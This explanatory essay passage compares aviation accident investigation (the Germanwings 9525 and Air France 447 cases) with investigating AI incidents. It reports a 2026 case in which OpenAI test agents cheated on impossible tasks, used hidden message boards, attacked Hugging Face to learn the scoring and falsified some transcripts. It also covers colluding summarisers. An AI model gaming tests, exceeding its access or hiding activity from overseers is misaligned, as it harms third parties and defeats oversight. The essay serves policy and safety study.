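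To prevent a repeat, the BEA had to ask how a pilot this ill could still be flying. The system relied on pilots to report their own illnesses between medical examinations. The BEA found three likely reasons why this had failed: the co-pilot probably feared losing his right to fly, he had no specific insurance against loss of income, and German rules did not clearly define when a danger to the public outweighs a patient's confidentiality.

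The last of these is the hardest to fix. If doctors had been required to report dangerously ill pilots, one of the several who saw this co-pilot would probably have reported him. But the same duty could deter other pilots from seeing doctors at all, much as fear of prosecution deters witnesses from talking to investigators. To account for this, the BEA's eleven recommendations combined clearer rules on confidentiality with ways to reduce the financial impact of losing a licence and support programmes for pilots.

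The BEA made no recommendation on cockpit doors after Germanwings 9525, although it studied them at length. Manufacturers had strengthened the doors against hijackers, which also kept the captain out. If the captain could always open the door, a hijacker could force him to open it.

### The prosecutor's press conference

After reading out the Germanwings voice recorder, the BEA suspected unlawful interference. A European regulation and a 2014 agreement with the French justice ministry then required it to tell the judicial authorities what it had found.

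On 26 March 2015, two days after the Germanwings crash, the Marseille prosecutor, Brice Robin, described the cockpit voice recording at a press conference. He named the co-pilot and said the man had deliberately started the descent. The flight data recorder was still missing. The BEA published its preliminary report on 6 May, and its final report identifies both pilots only by age, nationality and career.

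The disclosure quickly gave families an answer and ended speculation about a fault in one of the world's most common airliners. Robin also turned out to be right. But he had accused a named man before anyone could check the sound against the flight data, and the rules that protect cockpit recordings do little if an authority that lawfully receives one can describe it on television the next day. Investigators could have warned airlines immediately that a pilot had been locked out without naming anybody.

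### The Air France and Airbus trials

The safety and judicial investigations of Air France 447 cooperated with little visible friction. In 2011 the BEA lent the judicial authorities its ship and equipment to recover the remains of more than 100 victims, according to the BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330-203 registered F-GZCP and operated by Air France*. The later dispute was over whether the airline and the manufacturer had committed a crime.

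Investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, but an appeal chamber overruled them in 2021 and sent Airbus and Air France to trial for involuntary manslaughter. The trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. It found that they had made errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The prosecution appealed ten days after the acquittal.

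On 21 May 2026 the Paris court of appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) convicted Airbus and Air France and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It set out its reasons in *Les fautes retenues* (2026). The court found that Airbus had not designed the cockpit display so that pilots could understand the failure in its first seconds, and had not introduced a suitable stall recovery procedure before the accident. Airbus had also rated the loss of airspeed readings as "major", when a rating of "hazardous" could have grounded the aircraft, and had been slow to tell airlines what it knew about the icing. The court found that Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and had not acted properly on its own crews' reports of icing incidents in 2008 and 2009.

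The Cour d'appel de Paris held that each of these faults contributed to the deaths indirectly but certainly. It rejected the defence that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reported that the court also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The court was assigning legal responsibility, which the BEA had no power to do. Its finding would be hard to reconcile with the BEA's list of events if both were read as accounts of what happened in the cockpit.

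Both companies said they would appeal. Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, and pointed out that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecution's position at the first trial. No decision by that court had been reported by early December 2026.

Both trials took place long after the recorders were read out, so the opposite verdicts did not come from new recorder data. The verdicts depended largely on whether better training or an earlier warning would have saved the aircraft, and recorder data cannot show what a differently trained crew would have done.

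In *Crash du vol AF447*, the French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the conviction because the crash could no longer be attributed to an isolated human error. The BEA had presented the evidence for that view in 2012, in a report that assigned no blame. Because the BEA's investigation was separate from the criminal case, regulators and airlines had its recommendations almost 14 years before the conviction.

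Critics fear that such trials make companies secretive. French courts still hold them. In September 2026 one fined the airline Swiftair €225,000 over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people (France-Guyane, *Ouagadougou-Alger*, 2026). The Air France ruling only partly supports the critics' fear, since the court punished Airbus for keeping quiet about a known danger, which gives manufacturers a reason to speak up before a crash. The finding on the stall recovery procedure is more worrying. Airbus improved that procedure after the accident, and the court then faulted it for not having done so earlier. A manufacturer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that every safety improvement after a crash may be used against the company.

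## Investigating AI incidents on the aviation model

No treaty like the Chicago Convention sets out what governments must do after an AI incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm. The company that built the system usually investigates and decides what to publish. The one large outside investigation of 2026 took place only because OpenAI agreed to it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

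In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using software on their own. The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a program to break into through one specified security flaw. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a place to leave each other messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find clues to how OpenAI scored the test.

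METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent a third. The three spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

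After an air crash, the investigating authority has a legal right to the evidence. It invites the companies to help, and the NTSB can expel an airline from an investigation. In this investigation, by contrast, OpenAI invited METR and could have ended the work by not asking METR back.

OpenAI also chose the dates METR could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. METR therefore could not investigate the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. An airline with that power could have kept the BEA from examining the earlier Germanwings flight, on which the co-pilot seems to have rehearsed the fatal descent.

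METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, almost all about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry and planned remedies. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI had received warnings. One team noticed message board activity in late May, and another found more on 27 June after an automated alert. The BEA looked into earlier warnings after the Air France 447 crash, but METR had no mandate to ask why OpenAI had not acted sooner. Like METR, the NTSB cannot enforce recommendations, but it can make them and publicly grade the replies.

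The NTSB takes a voice recorder to its own laboratory and copies the whole recording. METR could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. On the first two visits, it worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, it received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler and broader search. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the team's understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" during that last visit. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit.

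OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. The NTSB also edits cockpit transcripts, but an airline can only object to a passage, not remove it.

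METR took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. More seriously, it depended on companies being willing to invite outside investigators. In a footnote to the report, the investigators wrote that concern about discouraging future invitations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. The NTSB does not have this problem because airlines cannot refuse to be investigated after a crash.

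Jackson and Ford, writing for the news site Transformer, gave OpenAI credit for bringing in respected researchers. They objected that three people had only six days, and that a company with a great deal at stake had decided who investigated and what they saw. METR thought it had been very valuable to bring in outsiders while OpenAI was still investigating. It said OpenAI had supplied more data whenever the first batch proved inadequate, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". But Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, wrote that nobody should have to rely on companies to volunteer this access.

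The investigation was not independent by the standard of Annex 13, because the investigators did not control its scope. It is still good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides almost no evidence of why OpenAI failed to stop them. Without the investigation, the public would have had little more than the companies' own accounts.

### Making an investigation compulsory

Existing rules did not require even this much. California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those that happen during training, testing or internal use. It also recommends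 requiring developers to plan how they will fix failures, and having someone check that they do.

Several proposals would create a body to investigate AI incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended an independent agency that would look for root causes and make safety recommendations. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a 2025 paper, goes further by proposing a government agency that could obtain documents and access to the model, and then require every relevant AI provider to improve its security. The NTSB cannot impose such requirements on airlines. An investigator who can issue orders gets quicker results, but may later have to judge whether one of those orders contributed to an accident.

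The proposal closest to the NTSB model is a bill that Senator Ed Markey introduced in September 2026. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board of five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses, study near misses and employ its own engineers and forensic experts. It would work separately from regulators and would not assign legal fault or liability.

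That last provision would not by itself keep the board's conclusions out of court. Congress had to pass a separate rule of evidence to do that for the NTSB. The bill also focuses on attacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so the board might have had to argue that Hugging Face counted.

In November, a bipartisan group of lawmakers proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). They also proposed safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents.

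Congress may also investigate on its own. House Democrats signalled in December that they planned to investigate AI firms, while Republicans complained that agencies were not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Congressional hearings can force disclosure, but the politicians who run them often want someone to blame.

### Keeping the evidence

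Investigators also need developers to keep the relevant records. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would require developers to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including telemetry and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

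Violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The same department would receive the reports and could order a system shut down, so this arrangement is closer to regulation than to a no-blame investigation. The duty to preserve evidence would be just as useful to an independent board.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say developers should keep activity logs, system documents and details of the tools the agent used. The logs should cover all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including prompts, web pages, written reasoning, actions and times. The system documents should include the exact version, its settings and a history of changes, and the tool details should include information such as permissions and any errors.

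Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files. The log shows the command and the reasoning written before it. The tool records show whether the agent should have had permission to delete anything, and the change history shows whether the behaviour began after an update. Without the tool records and change history, an investigator can describe the agent's mistake but may miss what made it likely, like an accident report that says a pilot pulled the wrong lever but omits that the levers were identical.

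The same method works on the Hugging Face incident. Ezell and colleagues look for causes in how developers built and trained a system, the circumstances it met, and its own errors. The circumstances included the impossible tasks. The agents' error was to assume that the scorer would check how they got their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. Training may also have contributed, since one researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, but METR could not follow this up because it was out of scope.

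Investigators can lose AI records to storage time limits, just as they can lose cockpit audio when a voice recorder tapes over it. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an investigation needs them or when the agent does riskier work.

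Thirty days can easily be too short. OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency in June 2026, and Johnson reports that OpenAI learned of it only in August.

### Where the comparison breaks down

According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, much of aviation's safety record comes from the systematic study of past failures, though AI differs in important respects. One difference is that investigators of AI incidents have no standard recorder to look for. The transcripts METR received gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run but not for individual actions, so METR had to estimate those. It checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Many transcripts also had small gaps.

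Regulators could fix much of this by specifying a format, as they did for aircraft. Preventing the system under investigation from changing its own record will be harder. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although every case METR found was a small and obvious test. Storing a second copy beyond the agents' reach would help, and a recording rule that didn't require one would be much less useful.

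There is also no agreed trigger for investigating an AI incident. Annex 13 treats a flight as an accident if someone is killed or seriously hurt, the aircraft suffers major damage, or the aircraft disappears, and people rarely argue over whether that has happened. But an AI agent may enter a computer system without breaking anything or leaving an obvious sign. Even the EU, which requires reports of "serious incidents", relies on non-binding texts to include serious cybersecurity breaches among them, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. Until governments settle on a definition, companies will decide for themselves in many cases what counts as an incident.

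Aviation investigators already deal with aircraft makers' trade secrets, which weakens secrecy as an objection to investigating AI incidents the same way. American law lets the NTSB publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, after notifying the company and hearing its comments. OpenAI withheld details of how it had trained and used the model behind about 95% of the agents, and a competitor might well have learned something from them. Under the same rule, an AI investigator could hear the company's comments and then make the final decision on publishing such details.

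Privacy is the more serious problem. A cockpit recording mostly captures a few people who know about the microphone, but an AI company's logs may contain the medical questions, business plans or photographs of thousands of customers who had nothing to do with the incident. The problem barely arose at Hugging Face because the transcripts came from tests. It would have been much harder to avoid in another 2026 case in which, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI's agents leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images. Investigators could see the full logs in confidence and publish a redacted version, as they do with cockpit audio, but they would hold far more private material about far more people.

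The shortage of outside investigators is also worse than in aviation. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. Its summary of one agent's malicious act did not mention that the act was plainly deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule it out. Using another developer's model would reduce the risk of collusion, though OpenAI might object to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

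### Replaying an incident

AI investigators have one major advantage over aviation investigators. If they still have the model, they can run the same situation again, change one detail and count how often the result changes. The Air France 447 investigators had no way to test whether the same crew would have recovered with better training.

Suppose an agent in a test tries to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. GovAI lists an attempt of this kind among recent incidents. The agent may have mistaken the project for part of the test. To check this, investigators could run the scenario many times, telling the agent in half of the runs that the project belonged to real, unrelated people.

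If the agent attacked just as often with this information, it would be hard to blame the attacks on a misunderstanding of the situation. A flight recorder cannot provide that kind of evidence. A drop in attacks would be harder to interpret, since the agent might just have suspected a test.

Ezell and colleagues point out that a replay needs the same version of the model and the same surrounding software. METR could not run the main model from the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. Hundreds of interacting agents would also be much harder to reproduce than one agent working alone. The Kill Switch Act's requirement to preserve weights would keep a replay possible if investigators were allowed to use them.

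AI transcripts also include written reasoning, an advantage over flight recorders, which do not store anyone's reasons. METR could see agents acknowledge in writing that the attack was outside their assigned task and then join it. But investigators should treat this reasoning as testimony, because it does not always match what produced the model's actions.

### Whether blame should stay out

Supporters of legal protection argue that companies will hide what might be used against them. The 2024 IAPS paper *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours, which would shield developers from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. It would combine these with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI recommends only a pilot, to encourage early and candid reports.

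Opponents think AI companies need more legal pressure. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that the prospect of expensive judgments and settlements can push developers towards safer practices. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, wants strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the company has access to the evidence.

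The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It also includes incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

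Aviation does not really support either side, because it has both no-blame investigations and lawsuits. A safe harbour that excused an AI company from paying for the harm would give the company more protection than airlines get. One that covered only what the company disclosed to investigators would be much closer to the aviation model.

Strict liability might even make candour less risky for the company. In a negligence case, an engineer's admission that she skipped a safety check could decide the outcome. Under strict liability, the company would owe compensation whether or not she skipped it, so it would have less reason to keep her quiet. It would still have a strong reason to hide that its system was involved. That makes GovAI's recommendation on more reliable attribution (ways to trace an agent's actions to their source) more important under strict liability.

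The case for protecting what people tell investigators is also stronger than the case for protecting data. A board with subpoena powers can demand logs from an unwilling company, but it cannot make an engineer volunteer that she thought of a test and never ran it. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found many of them forthcoming. They might have been less forthcoming if they had expected their answers to be read out in court.
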